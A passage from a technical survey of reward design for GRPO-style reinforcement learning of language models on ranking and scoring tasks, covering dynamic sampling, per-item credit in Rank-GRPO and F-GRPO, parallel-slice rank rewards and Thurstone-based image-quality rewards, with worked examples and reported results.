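This is 3 for $p = 0.5$, about 10 for $p = 0.9$ and 100 for $p = 0.99$. Avoiding such prompts takes less compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator to predict how often the policy will solve a prompt, and the policy answers only prompts of intermediate difficulty.

Other results for dynamic sampling are less encouraging than Yu and colleagues'. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% on four benchmarks with dynamic sampling and 71.2% without it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training maximizes but not accuracy on the task, and used considerably more computation. The gain probably depends on the prompts, since there is little to discard if few of them are very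 easy or very hard.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a different objection, that discarding hard prompts biases training towards those of middling difficulty. That is true, but plain GRPO has the same bias, since a group of all-wrong answers has no effect whether or not the program keeps it. Dynamic sampling only replaces such groups with useful ones. To learn from the hard prompts, the policy needs either more attempts at them, as *Reinforce-Ada* proposes, or a reward that distinguishes between wrong answers.

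In *RLRank*, Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth (2026) trained small language models to rerank documents, using rewards from an existing ranking model instead of human labels. Training hit what they call a "zero-gradient deadlock", where all the responses in a group earned the same reward. They resolved it by giving partial rewards.

Partial credit can help when every list in a group is faulty. Suppose a list earns nothing if it omits or repeats a document. A small model may write eight faulty lists that all earn 0, which gives it no way to learn what a valid list looks like. If the developer adds 0.01 for each document that appears exactly once, a list with nine such documents earns 0.09 and a list with six earns 0.06. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even this tiny difference produces full-sized advantages. The credit has to stay below what a valid list earns, or the policy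 may learn to write faulty lists instead.

With their fix, a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote whole lists reached an NDCG of 0.854 for the top ten documents after 515 steps, about 3% of a full run. A 3-billion-parameter model that compared documents in pairs picked the better one 76.1% of the time after 396 steps. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which model ranks better. Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth favour writing whole lists because this takes only one model call per search, while the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the list's length.

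Partial credit cannot separate identical answers when the reward depends only on the answer. The pairwise model, for example, picks one of two documents. If it picks the same one 95% of the time, all the answers will be identical in about 66% of groups of eight.

Ranking the responses also breaks ties, and Niu and colleagues do this when all the answers are correct. But none of these fixes replaces giving each response its own reward. If all the responses in a group share one reward by design, dynamic sampling discards every group and never fills a batch, and partial credit only changes the shared value.

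### The rest of the list adds noise

Rewards can differ within every group and still say very little about each response. Suppose a reward is the average quality of $N$ outputs,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i,$$

where the qualities $q_i$ are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$. Output $i$ contributes $q_i/N$ to the reward, and this contribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma/N$. The variances of the other $N-1$ contributions add up to $(N-1)\sigma^2/N^2$, so their total has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}/N$. The ratio is

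$$\frac{\text{effect of output } i}{\text{noise from the others}} = \frac{\sigma/N}{\sigma\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}.$$

With 24 outputs, the ratio of signal to noise is about 0.21, so the noise is nearly five times as large. The output's own quality accounts for 1/24, or about 4%, of the variance in its reward.

Suppose each output is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the reward is the share of right outputs in a set of 24. The policy answers the same input correctly in one set and wrongly in another. The correct answer gets the higher reward only 56% of the time. The rewards are equal in 11% of cases, and in the other 33% the wrong answer gets the higher reward because more of the other 23 outputs in its set were right.

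The errors average out, because the other outputs are as likely to raise the reward of a wrong answer as of a right one. But noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so it takes about $N-1$ times as many samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales signal and noise together. The policy then gets full-sized updates even when 96% of the variance comes from other outputs.

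The formula is a rough guide for Spearman correlation and NDCG, which aren't averages of independent qualities because moving one item changes the ranks of others. Longer lists should still make learning harder with these rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels* (Xu, Tran and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on this from small neural networks, not language models, trained to rank search results. Four reinforcement learning methods received only the NDCG of each complete list as a reward. Two supervised baselines could use the relevance grade of every document.

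| Method | Information used | Yahoo, about 23 documents per query | MSLR-WEB10K, about 122 documents per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaRank | every grade | 0.742 | 0.421 |
| Cross-entropy | every grade | 0.739 | 0.418 |
| PG Rank | one reward per list | 0.725 | 0.240 |
| DDPG | one reward per list | 0.670 | 0.207 |
| BCQ | one reward per list | 0.570 | 0.215 |
| REINFORCE | one reward per list | 0.555 | 0.257 |

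The figures are NDCG for the top ten documents. PG Rank is the method most like GRPO, because it samples whole rankings from a Plackett–Luce model and makes those with high rewards more likely. It scored 0.017 below LambdaRank on the shorter lists and 0.181 below it on the longer ones. By the formula above, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.21 with 23 documents to 0.09 with 122.

Xu, Tran and colleagues suggest the number of documents as one possible reason for the gap between the two datasets, but they also mention that Yahoo's features may be better and that Yahoo has about three times as many queries. They also ran PG Rank without a baseline, which adds noise that GRPO would avoid. The study shows that one reward per list can work nearly as well as full labels on lists of about 23 documents and that it did badly on the longer lists, but it doesn't establish that length was the cause.

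A developer can measure this noise by keeping one response fixed, resampling the other outputs that share its reward, and recomputing the reward several times. If the reward varies almost as much as it does when the response changes too, most of the advantage is noise. Unlike ties, this problem doesn't show up in the count of zero-variance groups, which may well be zero. A shorter list should help, if it is still long enough for a meaningful ranking.

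### A better output earns nothing extra

Policy gradients don't need a reward with a slope, but they do need better outputs to earn more. Ranking measures have plateaus, where an output can change a good deal without affecting the reward. If only one document is relevant, its position $r$ determines the whole score:

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}.$$

In a list of ten with the relevant document in third place, the NDCG is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$. The seven documents below it can be ordered in 5,040 ways, all with the same NDCG.

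This does no harm if those seven documents are equally useless, but if one of them is useful and unlabelled, the policy gains nothing by moving it up. A cutoff causes more trouble. When the measure counts only the top ten, moving the relevant document from place 40 to place 11 leaves the reward at 0, although that is most of the distance to the top ten. Moving it up one more place raises the reward to 0.29.

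Spearman correlation has plateaus as well, because correcting a score that is too low earns nothing if the order was already right.

Sampling more responses is less likely to break ties within a group when they come from a reward plateau than when they are coincidental. If the policy always ranks the relevant document between 30th and 50th, and the reward is zero throughout that range, every list in a group of 64 earns zero. The policy gets no reward until it happens to rank the document much higher.

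A developer can check whether a reward is too coarse without training a model, by making one small improvement to each of a set of stored outputs (for example, moving a relevant document up one place or a predicted score one point closer to the human score) and counting how often the reward stays the same. If the reward rarely changes, the developer can use a longer cutoff, finer grades or an added pointwise reward.

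### What happened in the text-similarity run

Song and colleagues give two explanations for the failure of their ranking reward. One is that ranking is too complex an objective for a model that hasn't yet learned the basic scoring rules, which they say often leads to "training collapse". The other is that one reward for a whole batch is too coarse, because a few poor responses can lower the reward for good ones. They don't specify how they distributed the batch's reward, and what went wrong depends heavily on that.

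In Song and colleagues' main experiments, a batch contains 24 inputs and the policy scores each one eight times. If the ranking run used the same sizes, it produced 192 scores per step. If they computed a single correlation over all the scores in a step and gave it to every response, all eight responses to each input had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the policy couldn't learn anything from the reward. The gain from 37.9 to 38.19 would then be chance variation in testing. This explanation fits the result but not the reported collapse, since a model can't collapse if the reward never changes its weights. They also trained with DAPO, and if its discarding rule was active, the run would never have filled its first batch.

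Alternatively, they may have computed eight correlations, one for each set of 24 predictions, and given each correlation to all the scores in its set. The advantages would then differ, but about 96% of their variance would come from the other 23 inputs. Learning would be very slow, and full-sized updates in mostly random directions could also damage the model. This reading seems the more likely of the two because it explains both the tiny gain and the collapses, but the evidence is thin.

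The remedy depends on which reading is right. If all 192 scores shared one reward, even a noisy reward for each set would be an improvement. If each set already had its own reward, the policy needs separate credit for each score, which Song and colleagues' slice rewards provide. It may also benefit from learning to score before it learns to rank, as in their two-stage training. The standard deviation of the rewards within each group would show which reading is right, because it is zero if all 192 scores shared one reward and positive if each set had its own.

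## Crediting each item in a ranked answer

Someone asks for a sailing film like *Master and Commander*, and a language model replies with 20 titles in order. The model writes the list as a single response, so GRPO can sample eight lists for the same request and reward each one with its discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The lists usually get different rewards, so the model can learn from them. But each reward applies to all 20 choices in a list, including some bad ones.

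### One reward for the whole list

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this from the reward, which comes only after the last token and is credited to every earlier token without discounting.

Take a list of three films, of which the first and third are relevant. With relevance of 1 or 0 and a discount of 2 for third place, the list's DCG is $1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5$. There are at least three ways to divide the credit:

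| Film | Relevance | Whole list | From this position onward | This film alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ordinary GRPO credits the irrelevant second film with the list's full DCG of 1.5. If the group's lists have an average DCG of 1.0, all three films get the same positive advantage, so training makes the irrelevant film more likely along with the relevant ones.

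Two thirds of that 1.5 came from the first film, which the policy had already written when it chose the second. Counting only rewards from each position onward removes the first film's share from the second film's credit. The second film still gets 0.5, because it may have influenced the choice of the third.

Crediting late films for earlier successes doesn't bias the update. Once the policy has written the first film, that film's contribution to DCG doesn't depend on the next choice, so it averages out just as a baseline does. This is only approximately true if GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Crediting films this way does add noise, mainly for those near the end of the list. If all 20 films are equally likely to be relevant, independently of each other, the first accounts for about 32% of the variance in DCG and the last for less than 2%.

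### How Rank-GRPO works

In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) treat each position in the list as a separate action. They train small models to recommend films in Reddit conversations. A film has relevance 1 if it is in the reference set for the conversation and doesn't appear earlier in the list. All other films, including repeats and titles outside the catalogue, have relevance 0.

Each film first gets a return, which is the credit it earns before the program subtracts a baseline. One version counts the DCG from position $k$ to the end of the list:

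$$R_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_{i,j}}{\log_2(j+1)}.$$

Here $i$ is the list and $N = 20$. The other version reduces the credit for later films by a factor of $\Gamma$ per position:

$$R_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_{i,j}}{\Gamma^{\,j-k}}.$$

With $\Gamma = 2$, the three films in the example would get 1.25, 0.5 and 1. As $\Gamma$ grows, later films count for less, and in the limit each film gets only its own relevance. Zhu and colleagues use this limit in their experiments, arguing that the user's request influences each choice more than the preceding films do.

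The program then compares the group's lists one position at a time. The advantage of film $k$ in list $i$ is

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_{i,k} - \bar R_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\bar R_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at position $k$ across the $G$ lists. Every token in the film's title gets this advantage.

If each film gets only its own relevance, neither the return nor the standardisation favours the top of the list. When only one list in a group of eight has a relevant film at a given position, that film's advantage is 2.65 whether the position is first or twentieth. Training still pushes the policy to put the film most likely to be relevant first, because the first position earns credit only for its own film. The second position gets the most likely of the remaining films, and so on. If the films' chances of being relevant are independent, this order also gives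 the highest expected DCG.

The training curves fit this account. Relevance at positions 15 and 20 rose and then fell, while relevance at positions 1, 2 and 5 kept rising. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a search engine that first retrieves relevant items and then moves them up the ranking.

The next step matters when training makes several updates from the same lists. GRPO then weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to limit how far the policy can move. Rank-GRPO uses one ratio per film, the geometric mean of the ratios of its $L$ tokens:

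$$w_{i,k} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } t)}\right)^{1/L}.$$

The root keeps long titles from hitting the limit sooner than short ones. If every token becomes 5% more likely, the probability of a two-token title rises by 10% and that of a twelve-token title by 80%, but $w$ is 1.05 for both.

Finally, Rank-GRPO penalises lists of the wrong length. If the policy stops before the twentieth film, the missing positions count as irrelevant and the token that ended the list gets a penalty of 0.1. Each film beyond the twentieth also gets a penalty of 0.1.

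### How much the finer credit added

Before reinforcement learning, all the models had supervised training on example lists built from GPT-4o's recommendations. The table shows NDCG for the top 20 films on the test conversations.

| Model size | Supervised only | GRPO | Rank-GRPO, each position onward | Rank-GRPO, own relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.0704 | 0.0945 | 0.1017 | 0.1079 |
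| 1 billion | 0.0819 | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 0.1153 |
| 3 billion | 0.0842 | 0.1170 | 0.1239 | 0.1283 |

Finer credit helped every model, but ordinary GRPO, with its coarse reward, still produced 64% to 83% of the best version's improvement. The standard errors are between 0.001 and 0.0025, so the advantage over GRPO is clear for the smallest model and less certain for the 1-billion-parameter one. The methods finished in the same order on a second dataset, ReDial, where the smallest model scored 0.159 after supervised training, 0.197 with GRPO, and 0.212 and 0.225 with the two versions of Rank-GRPO.

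In these runs, Zhu and colleagues used each set of lists for only one update, so the probability ratios were all 1 and can't explain the gains. Two smaller differences might contribute. Rank-GRPO gives every film equal weight regardless of the length of its title, and it has the length penalties. When they made two updates from each set of lists, all the scores fell, but the gap between GRPO and the best version widened for all three models, from 0.0134 to 0.0173 for the smallest. The per-film ratios probably help when there are two updates.

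Noise from the other items may not be enough to explain why the text-similarity run failed, given that ordinary GRPO succeeded with films. In the failed run, a ranking reward for the whole batch raised the correlation by only 0.3 points. If each set of 24 scores in that run had its own reward, its signal-to-noise ratio was about the same as for a list of 20 films. However, the film models had the benefit of supervised training first, and DCG concentrates its signal on the top few places.

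If noise affects late films most, removing the credit for earlier films should help them most. The results match this prediction in the two smaller models but not in the largest. Compared with GRPO, counting from each position onward increased the share of reference films found in places 6 to 20 by 8.8%, 8.2% and 4.1%, from the smallest model to the largest. In the first five places, the increases were 7.0%, 3.6% and 6.7%.

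### Comparing films that follow different lists

Rank-GRPO compares the third film in one list with the third film in another, although different films come before them. Suppose list A has named the two best films and list B has named neither. If B names one of them third, that film gets a positive advantage, while A's third film may get a negative one even if it was the best choice left. An exact comparison would need several continuations of every partial list, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length of the list.

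*FlexRec* (Pan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that rewards at the same position therefore aren't comparable and can bias the credit. The claim of bias seems too strong. To avoid bias, a baseline only has to be independent of the choice it is compared with, and the third films in the other lists meet this condition whatever came before them. The mismatch makes the baseline less accurate, which adds noise. Dividing by a different standard deviation at each position does change how much each position counts, but so would any division of this kind.

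Their alternative suits tasks where the policy has to order a fixed set of candidates. The credit for the item at position $k$ is the average drop in NDCG from swapping it with each lower item in turn. The example uses DCG for simplicity. Swapping the first film with the second lowers the DCG from 1.5 to 1.13, and swapping it with the third changes nothing, so the first film's credit is about 0.18. Swapping the second with the third raises the DCG to 1.63, so the second film's credit is −0.13, which is negative because a better film was still available. The third film has nothing below it to swap with.

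These swaps compare each choice with the real alternatives at that point in the list, which a comparison across lists can't do. But they require the relevance of every candidate to be known. Where labels are missing, Pan and colleagues use a critic that predicts the relevance and how uncertain the prediction is, and they give uncertain rewards less weight. They report gains of up to 59% in NDCG for the top five items, but this figure reflects the whole method, not the swaps alone.

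### Noise in the labels

Crediting each film separately doesn't help if the label for that film is arbitrary. On Reddit, an average of 5.3 people reply to each request in the film dataset, and 88% of the suggested titles are each named by only one person. In Rank-GRPO's training data, each reply is a separate example. A list that includes a film named in only one reply therefore earns credit for it only when the program draws that reply.

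*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a 2-billion-parameter model. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in Rank-GRPO's advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists earned the same reward. Combining all the replies to a request reduced that to 12%.

The ReMaRk method keeps Rank-GRPO's credit for each position but counts a film as relevant if anyone suggested it. It also samples each request equally often, instead of once per reply. After 2,000 steps, the 2-billion-parameter model's lists contained 22.5% of the reference films, compared with 21.0% for Rank-GRPO and 15.4% before reinforcement learning. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk reached Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score in 25% to 53% of the steps.

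Most of this gain is in speed. When Li and colleagues trained both methods until neither improved, ReMaRk's lead shrank to 0.14 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 9-billion-parameter one, both within the margin of error. The larger model needed 48 GPU-hours with ReMaRk and 117 with Rank-GRPO. One would expect this from removing noise, since training on a noisy but roughly correct signal can reach the same result with more samples. Combining the replies also helped ordinary GRPO with one reward per list, so developers can combine replies with or without finer credit.

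### Separate credit for choosing and ordering

*F-GRPO* (Surana, Mundada et al., 2026) divides the credit between two stages, shortlisting and ranking, instead of among 20 positions. The policy sees 20 candidates, writes a shortlist, and then ranks it, all in one response. The shortlist earns a reward for including relevant items, in any order. The ranking is scored by NDCG against the best possible order of that shortlist, so it isn't penalised for items the shortlist left out.

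Suppose response A has a coverage reward of 1.0 and an ordering reward of 0.5, while response B has 0.5 and 1.0. Ordinary GRPO adds the two rewards, gets 1.5 for both responses, and gives both an advantage of zero. F-GRPO subtracts the mean for each stage separately, so A gets an advantage of +0.25 for its shortlist and −0.25 for its ranking, and B gets the reverse. The policy can then learn to choose items as A did and order them as B did.

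Comparison with the GRPO baseline directly tests this change, because the baseline uses the same two rewards, starting model and group size of eight, but applies one combined advantage to the whole response. The table shows NDCG for the top five items, in percent.

| Task | 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO | F-GRPO | 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO | F-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, music artists | 58.6 | 65.5 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
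| MovieLens, films | 41.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| MuSiQue, evidence for answering questions | 69.2 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA, evidence for answering questions | 93.1 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 92.5 |

F-GRPO did clearly better than GRPO in most cases. It did about as well as GRPO on HotpotQA with the larger model, where GRPO already found 93% of the relevant passages and had little room to improve. On MovieLens with the smaller model, F-GRPO put the right film first less often than GRPO (21.5% of cases against 24.4%) but included it in the top five more often (61.1% against 56.4%).

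On MuSiQue, F-GRPO improved on GRPO mostly by finding more of the relevant passages. With the larger model, GRPO found 63.0% of them in its top three results and the same share in its top five, so the fourth and fifth results apparently added nothing. F-GRPO found 71.3% in its top three. The two methods did almost equally well on the top result alone, which suggests that GRPO had learned to pick one good passage but not to find the rest.

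Choosing the reward for each stage still takes care. Surana and colleagues also tried a shortlist reward that penalised irrelevant items, but it made the policy propose too few candidates on the recommendation tasks. Rewarding coverage alone instead raised the share of relevant items in the top five by 48% on LastFM and 85% on MovieLens. A shortlist can include some irrelevant items because the ranking stage can move them down.

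### Richer rewards for the whole list

A reward can include more information about individual items without giving each item its own credit. *GroupRank* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read up to 20 documents together and score each from 0 to 10. To rank 100 documents, the program splits them into five sets, scores the sets in parallel and sorts all the documents by score.

The reward for a correctly formatted response is

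$$R = \mathrm{NDCG@10} + 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{Recall@10} + 0.1 \cdot (1 - \mathrm{JS}).$$

Recall@10 is the share of relevant documents that rank in the top ten, and JS (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the distribution of the model's scores is from a target distribution. The JS term distinguishes responses that rank the documents in the same order but with different gaps between scores. GRPO still applies the total to every token, so a bad score for one document gets the same advantage as the good scores around it.

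On BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning, the full method reached an NDCG of 38.0 for the top ten documents, compared with 33.4 for supervised training alone. Removing the distribution term lowered the score to 35.6, and removing NDCG and recall lowered it to 35.8. The distribution term's removal did slightly more harm, so these figures don't support Long and colleagues' conclusion that ordering matters more than well-calibrated scores.

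The distribution term, worth at most 0.1, matters as much as terms worth up to 1.2, possibly because it breaks ties. When all the responses in a group produce the same order, only this term differs between them, and standardisation magnifies the difference.

Reading documents together also seems to help. The same trained model scored 35.2 when it read one document at a time and 38.0 when it read 20. However, it was trained only on sets of 5 to 20 documents, which may explain part of the gap.

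*PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines two learned rewards for pages of shopping recommendations. One reward model scores the page as a whole, including its variety, and another scores every item and averages the results. The program adds the two and gives the total as a single reward at the end of the list. Each item's score therefore affects the total, but it isn't credited specifically to the tokens that name that item.

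In an ablation on toys, removing one of the rewards lowered NDCG for the top 100 items by 15.2%, and removing the other lowered it by 17.8%. The paper is inconsistent about which drop belongs to which reward. Removing both lowered NDCG by 22.3%, so either reward alone gave less than a third of the gain from using both. This supports using both kinds of information, but it doesn't test crediting items separately, because no version did that.

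### Asking for only one document

*Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the credit problem by making each answer a single choice. The model reads a search query and 20 documents, reasons about them, and names the most relevant one. It earns 1 if the choice matches the label and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. Because the answer contains only one item, the response's reward is also the item's reward, though the reasoning tokens all still receive that same reward.

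To produce a full ranking, the program asks the model to pick the best document from small sets and moves each winner up a tree until the best one reaches the top. It then removes that document and repeats this for the next place. Like the pairwise model in *RLRank*, this method takes many model calls to rank one list.

Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average NDCG on BRIGHT from 0.193 to 0.205. A supervised version trained to name the document without reasoning scored 0.167. On two sets of ordinary web searches, the supervised version scored slightly higher than the reinforcement learning version (0.735 against 0.719, and 0.704 against 0.692). These comparisons change both the training method and whether the model reasons, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a finer reward, such as partial credit for the second-best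 document. That would be difficult with their main training data, in which usually only one document per search is labeled relevant.

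## Crediting each score when inputs are ranked together

When Song and colleagues gave a whole batch of similarity scores a single reward based on how well the batch was ranked, their model learned almost nothing. They solved this by giving each score its own reward, based on how far that score is from its proper place.

### A rank error for every score

The policy scores each of the $N$ inputs in a batch $G$ times. Song and colleagues put the first response to every input into one ranking, the second response to every input into another, and so on. They call these rankings parallel slices. With 24 inputs and eight responses to each, there are eight slices of 24 scores. Response $j$ to input $i$ then earns

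$$R_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{|\hat k_{i,j} - k_i|}{N-1},$$

where $\hat k_{i,j}$ is the rank of its score within slice $j$ and $k_i$ is the input's rank by human score.

Take the earlier example of four inputs, each scored twice, where using the correlation as the reward made every advantage zero. With rank errors, the rewards are:

| Input | True score | First prediction | Reward | Second prediction | Reward |
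|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2/3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2/3 |

For every input, GRPO now compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 2/3. Each correct score gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

Some noise remains, because a rank still depends on the other scores in the slice. Suppose a slice contains the predictions 3, 2, 4 and 5. The 2 for input B is right, but the inflated 3 for input A puts B last, so A and B each lose a third of their reward. If a second response also gives B a 2, but in a slice where A's score is right, it earns 1. GRPO then encourages the second response and discourages the first, although both gave B the same correct score.

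This noise is much weaker in a slice of 24. Suppose the human scores run evenly from 1 to 5, half of the policy's scores are right, the rest are one point too high or too low, equally often, and tied scores share their average rank. A sentence pair that deserves 3 but gets 4 then ranks between four and five places from where it belongs, which lowers its reward by about 0.19. Errors in the other 23 scores typically shift it by only about one place, or 0.04. With a shared reward, the noise from the other 23 was nearly five times as large as the signal. Longer slices should reduce the noise further, because the other scores' errors partly cancel out while the penalty for a one-point error stays about the same.

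Rank errors create a problem when the policy gives an input the same score in all eight responses, which happens easily with only five possible scores. A pointwise reward would be equal for all eight, so GRPO would give each a zero advantage. In parallel slices, the eight rewards usually differ because the other scores in each slice differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these accidental differences into full-sized advantages. Adding a pointwise reward, as Song and colleagues do, doesn't help because it is the same for all eight responses and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

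The slices also supply a pairwise reward. The dataset lists each pair of sentences twice in a row, with two different conditions, and people usually gave the two versions different scores. If the policy puts the two in the right order, the comparison earns

$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{|\hat\Delta - \Delta|}{4}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the human scores and $\hat\Delta$ the gap between the policy's. With human scores of 5 and 2 and predictions of 4 and 2, the reward is 0.875. A reversed order earns nothing, and neither does a tie, unless the human scores are tied too.

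### Ties among 24 scores

Song and colleagues don't give a rule for ranking tied scores, although ties are unavoidable with 24 inputs and five possible scores. The choice of rule can determine which score an error is attributed to.

For example, suppose five inputs have true scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and the policy predicts 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Only the first score is wrong. Counting ranks from the lowest score upwards, the rewards are:

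| Rule for ties | Reward for the wrong 3 | Reward for each correct 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied scores share their average rank | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Tied scores all take the lowest rank number | 1 | 0.75 |
| Position in the batch decides, wrong score first | 1 | 1 |
| Position in the batch decides, wrong score last | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the second rule, the wrong score gets full credit and the three correct ones lose a quarter of theirs. Counting from the top would catch this error but miss scores that are too low. Breaking ties by position, as an ordinary sorting function does, makes the reward depend on the order in which the program loaded the data. Average ranks are the safest choice, and Spearman correlation already uses them.

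### Does the slice size matter?

Song and colleagues tried five slice sizes with their 8-billion-parameter model:

| Inputs per slice | Spearman correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 47.16 |
| 24 | 48.18 |
| 32 | 47.44 |
| 40 | 47.18 |
| 48 | 46.78 |

They conclude that short slices give an unstable signal and that long ones make the ranking too complex to learn. This may be true, but the evidence is weak because they report only one result per slice length, without repeated runs or error bars, and the results differ by at most 1.4 points.

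They also varied the reward weights, the number of responses per input and the base value in the pairwise reward. These eleven alternatives scored between 47.30 and 47.98, which suggests how much results can vary for no clear reason. The default settings scored highest every time, but every comparison used the same default result of 48.18. If that run scored high by chance, it would make a slice size of 24 and every other default look optimal.

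In this method, the slice size is also the batch size. A slice of 48 inputs uses twice as much data per update as a slice of 24, so one pass through the data gives half as many updates. The best learning rate may also differ. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which covers 1,668 training runs on reasoning tasks, shows how easily such settings can account for a small gain. Giving extra rewards to intermediate steps helped early in training, but ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of that improvement.

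Even the worst slice size gave a result far above the 38.19 from the batch-wide reward, so the case for giving each score its own reward doesn't depend on slice size. Scores can also get separate credit without reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues trained the same model to output a number directly, with a loss based on Pearson correlation across a batch. That correlation has a derivative with respect to each score, so every score gets its own correction. This model reached 46.44, 1.74 points below the full method.

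### Comparing each score with an average

Rating image quality is another task where a model scores inputs separately and its scores are mainly useful for sorting. In *VisualQuality-R1*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to describe an image's quality, then rate it from 1 to 5. The model rates every image in the batch $G = 6$ times. Wu and colleagues compare each rating of an image with the average of the six ratings of each other image, whereas parallel slices would compare it with only one rating of each.

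They turn each comparison into a probability with the Thurstone model, which treats an image's perceived quality as normally distributed. If $s_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th rating of image $i$, and $\bar s_j$ is the mean rating of image $j$, the probability that $i$ is better is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_{i,k} - \bar s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the policy's ratings of images $i$ and $j$. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. A gap of 0.3 points therefore counts for more when the policy rates both images consistently than when its ratings vary a lot.

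If people rated image $i$ higher, the response earns $\sqrt{p}$, and if they rated it lower, it earns $\sqrt{1-p}$. If they rated the images equally, the reward is highest when $p = 0.5$. The program averages these rewards over all the other images in the batch. Suppose people preferred image $i$, the other image has a mean rating of 3.0, and the denominator is 0.5:

| Rating of image $i$ | Probability $p$ | Reward |
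|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The reward rises even before the order is right, so it has no plateau at the start. Raising the rating from 3.5 to 4.0 adds little, and if the batch also contains a better image, too high a rating reduces the reward from that comparison. So the rating tends to settle between the ratings of the worse and better images.

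Using the mean also fixes the problem of identical scores. Two responses that give an image the same rating are compared against the same averages and standard deviations, so they always get the same reward. If all six ratings agree, the advantages are zero.

Wu and colleagues trained on KADID-10K, a dataset of artificially distorted images, and tested on eight other datasets. The table shows average correlations with human ratings.

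| Training method | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.777 | 0.814 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 instead of a continuous one | 0.772 | 0.809 |
| Average of six probabilities instead of six ratings | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| The same, with both variances fixed at 1 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| Regression reward (Q-Insight) | 0.766 | 0.803 |

The full method has the best averages, but the differences are tiny and inconsistent across datasets. The 1-or-0 reward gave a higher Spearman correlation on two of the eight datasets, and fixing the variances gave a higher one on hazy images that software had cleaned up. Reducing the number of responses from six to four lowered the average Pearson correlation by only 0.003. No version compares a rating with a single rating of the other image, so the experiments don't show how much the averaging helps.

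The policy's ratings of the same image also became more consistent during training. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of growing confidence, but it also changes the reward by shrinking the denominator. When the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward for a rating 0.3 above the other image's mean rises from 0.85 to 0.999, so the continuous reward gradually becomes nearly binary. A policy could also be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by rating every image 3.5.

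### Why ranking leaves the scale open

A ranking reward uses only the order of the human scores, so any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the reward unchanged, as Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *PCQA-R1*. It doesn't matter whether people rated images from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, or whether one set of raters was stricter than another.

This makes it easier to combine datasets, as long as the program compares images only within the same dataset. Wu and colleagues added SPAQ, a collection of smartphone photos rated from 0 to 100, to the training data. Their ranking model's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.777 to 0.791, while Q-Insight's fell from 0.766 to 0.759, even though they had rescaled SPAQ's ratings to a range of 1 to 5 for Q-Insight. SPAQ is also one of the eight test datasets, so training on it favours both models. On the other seven, the ranking model's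 average rose by 0.011 and Q-Insight's fell by 0.013.

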